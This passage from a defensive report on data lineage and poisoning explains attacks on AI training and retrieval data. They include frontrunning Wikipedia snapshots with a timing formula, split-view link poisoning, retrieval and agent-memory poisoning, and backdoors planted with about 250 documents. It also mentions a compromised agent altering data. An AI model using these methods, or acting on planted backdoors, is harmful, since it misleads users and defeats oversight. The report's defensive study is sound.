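The hashes later helped LAION find links to suspected illegal images. In December 2023, a Stanford researcher reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child abuse, and LAION withdrew the dataset. Child-protection organisations gave LAION lists of hashes of known illegal images. LAION compared these with the hashes it had computed in March 2023 in response to the poisoning study, identified 2,236 suspect links without opening any of them, and released a cleaned version of the dataset in August 2024. LAION also said in its announcement that the stored hashes ensure that no unknown image can enter a training set assembled from the links, but this is true only for users who turn the check on.

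Hashes may also have been computed too late to detect a change. Nobody had saved the original files of LAION-400M, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. By August 2022, about 183 million of its images had changed at least slightly. CommonPool's compilers took links and captions from copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022, but downloaded the images between December 2022 and March 2023. If an attacker had bought one of the linked domains in 2021 and replaced an image, the published hash would match the replacement, and users who checked it would not detect the change.

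### Snapshots of Wikipedia

A dataset distributed as a single file avoids the problem with links, because every user gets the same copy. Wikipedia, for example, forbids programs from copying the live site in bulk and instead offers regular snapshots of all its articles, which developers often use to train language models. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75 per cent of the words in BERT's training data.

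Anyone can edit most articles, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false statement added at a random time is unlikely to be there when the snapshot program copies the article. An attacker can do better if he knows when that will happen. At the time of the study, the snapshots of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers, at about the same speed every time. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, also published the start time. An attacker could therefore estimate when the program would copy an article:

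copy time ≈ start of this snapshot + (copy time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

If the last snapshot reached the article on routers nine hours after it started, the next one probably will too. The attacker adds his false advice shortly before then. A volunteer removes it from the live article 40 minutes later, but the snapshot keeps it permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

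For ethical reasons, the researchers made no edits themselves. They worked out from the public edit history that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the snapshot, on average. In 18 months of edits, about 32 per cent of reversions took longer than an hour. Their final estimate was stricter. They couldn't observe the exact moment when the program copied an article, only an interval that contained it, so they counted an edit as successful only if it came before the interval started and survived until it ended. On this basis, they estimated that an attacker who tried once per article could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia.

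Nobody could poison that much in practice, because Wikipedia would block an account that made so many bad edits. The figure is better understood as the chance that an attempt to poison a randomly chosen article would succeed. An attacker targeting one subject needs to poison only a few articles, and can try again if a volunteer reverts the edits. Smaller editions are often easier targets because their snapshots take less time and are more predictable. Of 35 other language editions, 22 had a higher rate than English, and the highest was 25.3 per cent.

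A poisoned snapshot can have a complete and correct lineage. The record gives the right article, version and date, every user's copy matches the hash, and the model trains on exactly that file. But the snapshot was already poisoned when it was hashed, so the defence has to come before hashing.

Carlini and colleagues suggest two changes to the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots, which the joint NSA guidance later repeated. Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order, so an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for most of the day. If editors take an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism and a snapshot takes 24 hours, this would protect about 90 per cent of articles (1 − 2.5/24), unless the attacker used other accounts to restore the edit. Or Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day before publishing it and apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. Volunteers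 revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so the wait would reduce the vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth.

The router company could do something similar itself, because Wikipedia's public edit history provides unusually good record-level lineage. A week after taking a snapshot, the company could check which copied versions volunteers had reverted and leave those articles out. It should count only reversions by established editors, because an attacker could otherwise get good articles removed by reverting them.

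All of these measures depend on somebody noticing the bad edit. They work less well for articles that few people read, and they don't help against edits too subtle for a human reader to question.

### Open crawls

The developer of the router company's base model probably used text from Common Crawl, a non-profit project that copies pages from across the web and makes them available to everyone. Many well-known training datasets, such as FineWeb, consist of filtered Common Crawl text. An attacker can get text into such a dataset by publishing a page on his own website and waiting for the crawler to copy it, without altering any existing data.

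Comparing a page with an earlier version can't reveal that its owner wrote it to corrupt a model, because the page was bad from the start. The record shows the correct address and date, and the hash is valid. The owner was entitled to publish the page, so only the intent behind it makes it improper. Carlini and colleagues explain that open crawls lack both the trusted "golden" version that a list of links can have and the trusted editor that Wikipedia has. Comparing one crawl with the next doesn't help much either. A news site's front page may change completely in a day, so an attack wouldn't stand out from normal changes.

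One suggested defense is to look for agreement across websites, for instance by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many of them. An attacker would have to pay for many websites, but expired domains may be too cheap for this to be much of an obstacle. The rule would also remove genuine information that only one site has, such as a small manufacturer's instructions for its own router.

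Copies of a page can also be compared across separate archives. *ReGKG-2025* (2026) describes a news dataset whose compilers filled a gap in 2025 with articles from both Common Crawl and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and published a file with the provenance of each record. If two archives copied the same page months apart and the text agrees, it is unlikely to have come from an attacker who controlled the page only briefly. The comparison cannot rule out an attacker who controlled the page the whole time.

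Users of open crawls often don't have the original pages. Common Crawl offers the raw pages with extensive metadata, and a version with only the extracted text. According to *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), the raw files from 2013 to 2024 take up about 5.9 petabytes and the text files 751 terabytes, and many people choose the text because it needs less processing. But an investigator checking whether a page contained hidden text or suspicious code needs the raw file.

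### Source records in recent datasets

Several datasets from 2025 and 2026 come with detailed source records, often for legal rather than security reasons. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text, used an existing library of source and licence records to decide which question-and-answer datasets it could include. The same records would let a user remove everything from a source later found to be bad.

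*RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, goes furthest towards letting users check the data themselves. Its compilers publish an index of documents with their addresses and crawl history, partly because European law is unclear about redistributing the text. When a user retrieves a document from the underlying archive, the software hashes the text and compares the hash with the identifier in the index. This also causes false alarms, because the software reads the text of PDF files from images of the pages and doesn't always read the same page the same way. Hashing the PDF file itself would avoid this.

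Some recent records don't track individual documents. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) promises to list every training source, its token count and how often the model saw it, so that others can rebuild the dataset where licences allow. If someone replaced a few thousand pages in one source with others of the same length, these totals would stay the same. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run with a fixed document order, which helps an auditor confirm which records the model saw and when. About 80 per cent of its data comes from the web through public datasets compiled by others, so it includes any bad pages they failed to filter out. The developers also didn't remove overlaps between two of those datasets, so a poisoned page in both could appear twice.

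Some datasets are still published as lists of links. *LAION-BVD* (2026) provides 1.3 billion video addresses, all on YouTube, Vimeo or Dailymotion. Those domains are unlikely to expire and be bought by someone else, which removes the cheapest form of split-view poisoning. But the compilers downloaded only 80 million of the videos, so they can't have hashed the contents of more than about 6 per cent.

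Collections that are small or contain old material can be much easier to trace. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset of photographs for detecting dog droppings, is available under content addresses. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish writing from before 1918, includes an identifier and source for every document. An investigator who doubts a passage in the corpus may be able to check it against the printed book, which is the closest thing to a trusted first version available for text from the internet.

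The router company can't make these checks on a base model whose developer doesn't disclose what it was trained on. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about their training data, found gaps in the documentation that persisted from one release to the next. It found no evidence that the undisclosed data was bad, but notes that a dataset's size doesn't show where its contents came from.

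## Retrieval databases

The router company can check a web dataset before training on it, but the documents its assistant uses change every day, so there is no obvious time to check them. The company's programs also keep making new copies of each document, and the assistant reads only the last copy.

### From the refund policy to the prompt

The refund policy starts as a PDF file from the legal department. A parser extracts its text, including invisible text such as white letters on a white page. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) cites attacks that hide instructions in invisible text, which survives the conversion. The lawyer who approved the PDF wouldn't see those instructions, so someone has to approve the extracted text as well, and the record needs that text's hash and the parser's version. Rerunning the approved parser and comparing hashes would also reveal text that an intruder had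 altered by modifying the parser.

A program then splits the text into chunks of perhaps 200 words. Changing the splitting rule can cause errors even if the text stays the same. If one chunk ends with "customers can return a router within 14 days" and the next begins with "unless they have opened the box", the assistant may retrieve the first chunk without the exception. A record of the splitter's settings and each chunk's position in the source would show where the text was split and why.

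Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the search program can find passages that share no words with the question. An attacker can target this model instead of the documents. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, describes TrojanRAG, which trains the embedding model so that questions containing a trigger retrieve the attacker's text. The company needs the hash and lineage of the embedding model as well as those of the language model.

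The index stores each vector with the chunk's text and an identifier. An intruder with the database password could replace the support number in the refund chunk with his own. The PDF's hash would still match the signed lineage entry because the PDF hasn't changed, but the assistant reads the text in the index, not the PDF. Detecting the change requires hashing the text now in the index and comparing the result with a hash of the original chunk.

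An attacker could also leave a chunk's text alone and overwrite its vector. If he replaces the refund policy's vector with that of a chunk about resetting the router, the policy will turn up for questions about resets and disappear from questions about refunds. The policy's text will still match its hash, so to detect the change, the company has to hash the vector too or recompute it from the text.

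A more ordinary problem is that old entries can remain in the database after the source changes. When the refund period changes from 30 days to 14, the indexing job may add the new chunk but fail to delete the old one. Tran and colleagues describe a related case in Microsoft Copilot for Microsoft 365, where researchers got a workflow to reveal content from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

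When a customer asks a question, the search program converts it into a vector and picks the K chunks (often five) with the most similar vectors. An attacker can keep the refund policy out of the answer by adding texts that rank above it. This wouldn't change the policy's record, so the company needs a log of the ranking for that question. A program then assembles the prompt. It may drop passages that don't fit, and an intruder may have changed the instructions around the passages, so the log should also contain the finished prompt.

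### Records for each chunk and each answer

These fields would cover the steps up to the index:

| Field | Example | Change it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source version | Refund policy, version 2, with the PDF's hash | An old version is still in the index |
| Position | Characters 1,204 to 2,310 of the extracted text | A new splitting rule has separated a rule from its exception |
| Content hash | SHA-256 of the chunk's text | Someone edited the text in the index |
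| Parser and splitter | Versions and settings | A modified program added or dropped text |
| Embedding model and vector hash | The model's hash, and SHA-256 of the vector | Someone replaced the model or overwrote the vector |
| Writer | Indexing job, run 8,841, started by the document's approval | No approved job wrote the entry |
| Time | Written 3 March, withdrawn 9 June | A withdrawn entry is still active |

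The record contains enough information for a program to rebuild the chunk from the approved source and compare the result with the index. Different hardware can produce slightly different vectors, so the program should accept a rebuilt vector that is almost identical to the stored one. If the 20,000 documents produce 100,000 chunks, each with a vector of 768 numbers, the vectors take up only about 307 megabytes, so the company could check all of them regularly. The company should keep the hashes in a separate, protected log.

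Vector databases generally let developers attach fields like these to each entry, but the developers have to fill them in. Some frameworks for building retrieval systems record a few of them automatically. The indexing function that LangChain introduced in 2023 stores a hash of each chunk, the time of writing and a source identifier so that it can skip unchanged documents. Developers must still record the parser, the embedding model and the writer themselves. General lineage catalogues don't necessarily capture this information either. DataHub, for example, lacks automatic lineage for Elasticsearch and MongoDB.

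For the log of answers, Cui and Liu provide a useful model. Their system, RAGCharacter, records four things each time it answers a question:

1. The chunks that the search returned, with their identifiers.
2. The chunks that actually went into the prompt.
3. The complete prompt and the model's answer.
4. The position of each chunk within the prompt.

The company should add the content hash of each chunk, the time, and the versions of the search program and language model. If the assistant answers 5,000 questions a day and each entry takes 10 kilobytes, a year of logs takes about 18 gigabytes. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage, since the log contains everything customers typed.

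Without this log, an investigator would have to rerun the search later, on a database that has since changed. If an intruder replaced the support number at noon and restored the correct one at one o'clock, the current index would contain no trace of the change.

### Poisoned texts from a permitted source

Lineage records show who added a text to the database, but they look normal if an attacker used a permitted route. The company then needs traceback to find which text led to an answer.

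Suppose the company also imports answers from its public customer forum. An outsider posts five messages that begin "Which number do I call about a refund?" and then give his own number. The approved import job writes a valid lineage record for every chunk.

Such an attack works only if the search program ranks the text highly for the target question and the text gets the language model to give the attacker's answer. In the simpler version of PoisonedRAG, a widely studied attack, the attacker gets the text ranked highly by putting the question itself at the start. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested this and eight other attacks on five question-answering datasets, adding five poisoned texts for each target question. The attacks succeeded for 69 to 100 per cent of the questions. The smallest database held 2.7 million texts, so the five texts added for a question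 made up less than 0.0002 per cent of it.

An attack's success also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini by default. Cui and Liu tested six models against five attacks. They found that GPT-5-mini declined to answer 88 to 97 per cent of the time and repeated a planted claim 3 to 10 per cent of the time. With that model, customers would get fewer fraudulent phone numbers, but they would also get few answers.

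### How RAGOrigin works

Zhang and colleagues developed RAGOrigin to find the poisoned texts after someone reports a wrong answer. It needs the question, the wrong answer and access to the database. Its users don't need to know how the attack worked or what is inside the language model, so a company that rents its model from another provider can use it.

RAGOrigin first determines how much of the database to examine. It ranks all the texts by their similarity to the question and divides them into groups of K. It gives the language model the question with the first group, then with the second, and so on. Each time, a second language model checks whether the result matches the reported wrong answer. RAGOrigin stops when half of the groups so far have failed to reproduce that answer.

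In the forum example, suppose K is five and the first two groups produce the fraudulent number, but the third and fourth don't. Half of the four groups have then failed to produce it, so the search scope is the top 20 chunks. The search goes beyond the five chunks in the original prompt because a poisoned text in sixth place may have had no part in this answer, but would move up once the company deleted the other poisoned texts.

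RAGOrigin then gives each text u in the scope three scores, where q is the question and r the wrong answer:

- Embedding similarity, ES(u), measures how close the vectors of u and q are.
- Semantic correlation, SC(u), is the average log probability that a language model assigns to the words of q after reading u. A text about refunds makes a question about refunds easier to predict.
- Generation influence, GC(u), is the average log probability of the words of r after the model has read u and q.

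The genuine refund policy would get high values for the first two scores, because it is relevant. It should get a low value for the third, because it doesn't contain the fraudulent number. The scores have different scales, so RAGOrigin converts each one to a number of standard deviations above or below the average for the scope, then takes the mean:

responsibility(u) = (ES′(u) + SC′(u) + GC′(u)) / 3

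In its last step, RAGOrigin uses k-means clustering to divide the texts into two groups by score, and labels the group with the higher average as poisoned. This avoids a fixed threshold, which would be hard to choose without knowing how many texts the attacker added. But the clustering produces two groups even if nobody has poisoned anything, so the method always labels some texts as poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest first asking the language model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the database probably did not cause the error. This test correctly identified 97 per cent of the wrong answers they had collected from systems without poison. It would not identify an error that came from a legitimate but outdated document. RAGOrigin might still find that document, and the document's lineage record would show that it was an old version rather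 than an attack.

### Results on seven datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin against fifteen attacks. Five of the nine published attacks plant a false answer, and the other four make the system refuse to answer. The rest include three ways of disguising poisoned texts that the researchers designed with full knowledge of RAGOrigin. These are some of the results, rounded to the nearest per cent:

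| Test | Texts classified correctly | Harmless texts flagged | Poisoned texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine published attacks, Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 97–100% | up to 3% | 0% |
| The same attacks, 16.7 million texts | 98–100% | up to 2% | up to 1% |
| The same attacks, ELI5 (open-ended questions) | 100% | up to 1% | 0% |
| Disguised versions of the attacks, Natural Questions | 97–100% | up to 4% | 0% |
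| Attack that needs two texts together, five datasets | 96–100% | up to 4% | up to 2% |
| Attacker also deletes all the correct texts, Natural Questions | 99–100% | 0% | up to 2% |

After the researchers deleted the texts that RAGOrigin flagged, the published attacks succeeded on at most 1 per cent of the questions. The attack that needs two texts is an especially hard test, because RAGOrigin scores each text separately and neither text produces the wrong answer alone.

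The seven datasets overlap, since the collection of 16.7 million texts combines three of the others. The percentages apply to the small search scope, not the whole database. In many of the tests on Natural Questions, about half the texts in that scope were poisoned. A filter that looked for unnatural wording labelled every text harmless, so it missed all the poisoned ones but still classified 50 to 64 per cent of the texts correctly.

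Choosing which texts to examine seems to matter more for RAGOrigin than combining its three scores. On Natural Questions, it classified 89 to 100 per cent of the texts correctly with any one score alone. When it used all three scores but examined only the top five texts, the figure fell as low as 20 per cent. This is probably because all five were poisoned, so dividing them into two groups labelled some of them as clean.

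One investigation takes about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors, compared with about 1.3 seconds to answer a question. Using GPT-4o-mini cost at most $0.0004 per case.

### RAGForensics, TRACE and RAGCharacter

RAGForensics is an earlier method from much of the same team. It retrieves the top K texts, asks a language model which of them are poisoned given the question and the wrong answer, removes those, and repeats until the model finds no more. Zhang and colleagues found that it worked well against planted answers but poorly against attacks that cause refusals. Those attacks still succeeded for 55 to 97 per cent of the questions after the researchers deleted the texts RAGForensics had flagged. The poisoned texts in these attacks contain instructions, which probably mislead the model judging them.

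TRACE doesn't need a report of a wrong answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, designed it to check the retrieved documents before the model answers. It relies on the fact that an attacker usually plants several texts with the same false answer. For each token in a document, it calculates

influence = ‖∇ log P("Yes, the answer is:")‖

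where the gradient ∇ measures how much a small change in that token's embedding would change the probability of the phrase in quotation marks. TRACE collects the most influential words and keeps those that recur in several documents. It then repeats the calculation with each of these words in place of the phrase, and raises an alarm if influential words again recur. The company would need access to the model's internal calculations, which providers of closed models generally don't give.

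Chen and colleagues report that TRACE achieved detection rates above 90 per cent for nearly all the models they tested and could keep false alarm rates below 10 per cent, but these figures come from different settings. At a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88 per cent of poisoned document sets and raised false alarms on 13 per cent of clean ones. If an assistant answered 5,000 questions a day and five of them retrieved poisoned documents, TRACE would raise about four real alarms and 657 false ones each day. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend TRACE only for initial screening.

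TRACE may be especially difficult to use in a help centre. Its false alarm rate rose to 39 per cent when at least three genuine passages supported the same correct answer, though this test had only 17 questions. Several of the company's documents probably mention the 14-day refund period, and they should agree. TRACE also isn't designed for attacks that use a single document, such as the intruder's edit to one index entry.

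RAGCharacter, Cui and Liu's system, looks for the words in a passage that caused a wrong answer. It starts from the logged prompt and a report of the wrong answer. It first hides the wrong answer in the highest-ranked passage that contains it and reruns the model. If the error persists, it hides whole passages one at a time, then sentences within the most suspicious passage, then phrases within those sentences. Finally, it repeatedly halves the chosen phrase to find a shorter piece of text whose removal still stops the error. Limits on each stage allow a few dozen extra model calls per round, for up to three rounds.

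This precision is useful when an intruder has changed one number in an otherwise correct document, because deleting the whole chunk would also delete the refund period. Cui and Liu used an F1 score to measure how well the marked characters matched the planted text, where 100 per cent is a perfect match. Average scores ranged from 86 to 98 per cent on Natural Questions and from 69 to 96 per cent on MS-MARCO, a larger collection with noisier search results. The five attacks they used didn't include the refusal attacks that defeated RAGForensics. Their method also relies partly on finding the wrong answer in the text, which Cui and Liu say may bias it towards detecting attacks that state the answer openly.

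| Method | What it needs beforehand | What it identifies | Reported accuracy | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGOrigin | Question, wrong answer, database | Passages | 97–100% of texts classified correctly | About 2 seconds |
| RAGForensics | Question, wrong answer, database | Passages | 95–99% for planted answers, 22–58% for refusals | 5 to 17 seconds in Chen and colleagues' version |
| TRACE | Retrieved documents, access to the model's gradients | Recurring words, often the planted answer | 88% detection with 13% false alarms | 1 to 9 seconds |
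| RAGCharacter | Question, wrong answer, logged prompt | Characters within a passage | F1 of 69–98% | A few dozen model calls per round |

The accuracy figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the four methods. The times also come from different computers. Zhang and colleagues found that RAGForensics was about as fast as RAGOrigin, whereas Chen and colleagues timed their own reconstruction of it.

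### Investigating a wrong phone number

Suppose a customer complains on Thursday that the assistant gave her a support number, and the man who answered asked for her card details. The company could combine traceback and lineage as follows:

1. The investigator finds the answer in the log and retrieves the exact prompt, which contained five chunks.
2. He replays it with parts of the text hidden. The fraudulent number disappears from the answer when he hides a few characters in the third chunk.
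3. He looks up that chunk's lineage record. If the chunk doesn't match its recorded hash, someone edited the index, and the database's access log may show which account did it. If it does match, the record leads to the source, such as a forum post or an editor's approved revision.
4. He uses RAGOrigin to look for similar texts that ranked too low to enter this prompt, and lineage to list everything else from the same account.
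5. He searches the answer log for the chunk's hash. This shows which other customers received an answer based on it, so the company can warn them.

Traceback and lineage cannot replace each other. Traceback narrows the search from 100,000 chunks to a few characters, and lineage connects those characters to an account and to other customers.

The investigator also has to check the repair by asking the original question again once the index has the corrected chunk. The corrected chunk gets a new vector and possibly a new rank, and another poisoned text may take its place in the prompt. Cui and Liu's test does not cover this, because they hide text in a fixed prompt without running the search again.

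The database may have changed before the investigation starts. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by adding ten relevant texts for each question after the wrong answer, and RAGOrigin still classified 98 to 100 per cent of texts correctly. However, the poisoned texts were still in the database, and if the attacker had removed them, only the answer log could have preserved them.

An attacker can also misuse traceback by reporting a correct answer as wrong. If he complains about the advice to keep the firewall on, RAGOrigin may flag the genuine security guide, and a company that automatically deletes flagged texts would then delete the guide. Zhang and colleagues call this a false-flag attack and recommend that a person verify the result. That person can check the lineage record, which would show that the flagged chunk matches the version the security team approved.

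### The stored memory of agents

Some AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, save notes for later use. If the company's assistant also issues refunds, it might save "this customer can get refunds without a receipt" and retrieve the note months later. These notes resemble a retrieval database, but the agent writes the entries itself. The "writer" field would therefore name the agent for every note, whether the information came from a manager, a help document or the customer's own claim.

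A useful record would link each note to the conversation it came from, the person in that conversation, and the hashes of the chunks and earlier notes in the prompt. If the assistant reads a forged forum post and saves its fraudulent phone number as a note, deleting the post doesn't delete the note, and the assistant may use that note to write others. The company could trace the links forward from the post to find all the notes derived from it.

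Research has so far dealt with parts of this problem. Tran and colleagues describe an attack called BRRA, which adds biased documents to a database, collects the resulting biased answers, and adds texts based on them to the database. They also discuss AgentPoison, an attack on agents' memories and knowledge bases whose texts are retrieved only when a question contains a trigger. RAGOrigin correctly classified 100 per cent of AgentPoison's texts on Natural Questions, but that test used an ordinary question-answering database, and the attack aimed to make the system refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work, because a traceback method would also have to consider the earlier messages. An agent's memory can span hundreds of conversations.

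### Unreported errors and approved sources

RAGOrigin, RAGForensics and RAGCharacter all start after someone has noticed a wrong answer. The customer who called the fraudulent number may never learn it was wrong, or may blame the man who answered rather than the assistant. Customers are even less likely to report an attack with a trigger, since few of them will see its effect.

Some lineage checks don't depend on reports. If the company rebuilds its chunks from the approved sources every night and compares them with the index, it can find the intruder's edit by the next morning. This check would miss the forged forum posts, because they are in the source and the import job copied them correctly.

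The hardest case is an unreported error in a source the company trusts. Suppose a router manufacturer's official manual tells customers to switch off the firewall before every update. The signature is valid, the index matches the manual, and the assistant repeats the instruction accurately. Traceback could identify the manual within seconds, but someone who knows about router security would first have to read the answer and doubt it.

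## Manipulation that accurate lineage records do not reveal

A manual that wrongly tells customers to switch off the firewall would pass every check on the router company's records, and so would several kinds of deliberate manipulation. Even if the company has recorded every change, all the hashes and signatures are valid, and the assistant used exactly the recorded data, an attacker can still succeed. The data may have been harmful before the company recorded it, or the attacker may have had permission to change it. Each record may look fine on its own, or the attacker may have changed something the company doesn't treat as data.

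Fully open language models come close to this situation, because their developers publish the weights, training data and training code. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on such models in *Can Open Be Too Open?* and concluded that a user would still find it hard to identify a poisoned one. There is too much data to inspect closely enough, and a backdoor may need only a few documents.

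### A few hundred harmful documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Under that assumption, larger datasets would be safer because the attacker would need more poisoned text, such as 260 million tokens for a dataset of 260 billion. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

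The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

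The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the perplexity of the model's output rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

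In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage. The team fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. The router company therefore can't count on a million good records to make the contractor's 300 bad ones harmless.

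Souly and colleagues arrived at the figure of 250 by testing only a few simple behaviours, and they say that more complex ones may need more data. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) cites their study for the claim that such backdoors persist across fine-tuning, but the study leaves that question open. In some of its experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

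### Reviewing sources when 250 documents are enough

The largest model's training text contained about 260 million documents, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each, and roughly one in a million was poisoned. Reviewers would need to read a random sample of 3.1 million documents to have a 95 per cent chance of reading at least one poisoned document. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 26,000 hours, and they would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

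Grouping documents by source helps if all 250 poisoned documents come from one website, but much less if the attacker publishes one on each of 250 websites, because no site then looks unusual. Training a model without one of those sites would leave 249 poisoned documents, probably enough for the backdoor to work. If an attacker planted 500 and half were removed, the remaining 250 would still be as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

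Content screening is the best defence against manipulation that lineage records miss, because it examines the text itself. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from secret modification, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) calculate that if a filter removed 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, an attacker would have to plant about 250,000 documents to get 250 through. Those 250,000 documents would still make up only 0.00029 per cent of a hypothetical training set of 100 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough to poison a model hundreds of times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained.

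Banerjee and Aarne use this calculation to show how accurate filters must be. But a filter that forces an attacker to publish 250,000 documents instead of 250 is a considerable obstacle, and that many documents are harder to publish without a shared origin that lineage could reveal. An attacker who knows how the filter works, though, may be able to write 250 documents that all pass. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping the filter's details secret, which conflicts with publishing a full lineage record. The company could publish the filter's hash and show the code only to an auditor.

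This kind of attack may already have happened outside a laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model, and the text let users bypass the model's safeguards. Their source is an account Pliny co-wrote, so it doesn't independently confirm the attack. If the account is right, an accurate lineage record would have listed the repositories as ordinary sources.

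### People and programs with permission

The NSA guidance tells organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment they take it in. This is difficult even for companies with large security teams. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that leading AI developers have acknowledged they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

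ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. The company accused the intern of deliberately sabotaging its model training, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the alleged motive was dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources, and that ByteDance said its official projects were unaffected. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. The alleged tampering involved code rather than data, so every dataset could have matched its recorded hash throughout.

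Contractors who label or write examples are a more direct risk to data. Banerjee and Aarne think that companies probably check the data for later training stages less carefully than web data, because they expect attacks to come from outside. Careless work can also hide deliberate harm, because a saboteur's labels will not stand out if many honest workers' labels also look wrong. Hershkovitz cites research that found that 25 to 35 per cent of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, looked suspicious or unreliable.

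A supplier can do the same on a larger scale by signing a delivery of 50,000 dialogues, some of which it has poisoned. The signature will correctly show who sent them. The company can check a sample before accepting the delivery, but the supplier chose the contents and may know what the company usually checks.

AI agents are a newer kind of insider. Hershkovitz warns that an attacker who compromises an agent with access to a company's data could use it to redirect, filter or alter what it collects. Suppose the router company lets an agent correct labels, and it normally makes 5,000 corrections a day. An alarm based on the number of changes wouldn't be triggered by 300 bad ones.

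The obvious defence is to require a second person to approve each change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for changes to datasets and to the programs that filter them, but they do not measure how many attacks it prevents. A simple calculation suggests it could work against an attack that needs hundreds of records. If a reviewer had only a 2 per cent chance of noticing each of the contractor's 300 bad answers, she would have a 99.8 per cent chance of noticing at least one.

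The calculation assumes that she reads every answer and has an independent chance of noticing a problem in each one. The 300 answers probably resemble one another, so a reviewer who sees nothing wrong with the first may see nothing wrong with the rest. The calculation also fails if she approves answers in batches without reading them.

If an agent makes the changes, a second copy of the same agent is a poor reviewer, because both copies may have the same backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) also proposes a separate check, for agents that write software. The agent submits evidence that an important change meets the stated security rules, and a separate checker verifies the evidence before the change takes effect. The router company could require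 the same for labels, for example by having the agent name the help document that supports each correction.

### Correct labels and innocent examples

In clean-label poisoning, an attacker adds records with correct labels and harmless-looking contents, so a reviewer may read every record carefully and find nothing wrong. Suppose the company trains a program to recognise router models from customers' photos. An attacker contributes photos of model A, correctly labelled "A", after changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The changes make the photos resemble model B in the features the program relies on. After training, the program may mistake some photos of model B for model A.

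A lineage record for the photos would show a known contributor, the right label and a valid hash. A second reviewer would also approve the photos, because they would look like model A to anyone.

Similar attacks work on text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied the variant of subliminal learning that works through ordinary answers. The hidden preference, such as a liking for the United Kingdom, passed to nearly all the models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none consistently stopped the attack. In one, a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked judged the examples. In another, a model reworded every answer.

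The researchers also trained a classifier on poisoned examples to recognise others. It had to choose between clean data and four hidden preferences, and was right about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. This is strong evidence that content screening can't be the only defence.

The attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, a weakness that helps the company. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. One possible reason is that ordinary examples never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to counteract it, whereas every ordinary answer can weaken a general preference.

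In most of their tests, Draganov and colleagues poisoned the entire dataset. An attacker would have to supply about 419,000 records to poison 40 per cent of the router company's dataset, and lineage would immediately show that so many came from one source. The company could therefore limit how much of its dataset any one supplier provides. This should weaken a hidden preference, but it wouldn't stop a backdoor that needs only a few hundred records. The evidence that a limit would help is also weak, because the researchers varied the percentage for only one preference and one model.

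### Selection, omission and order

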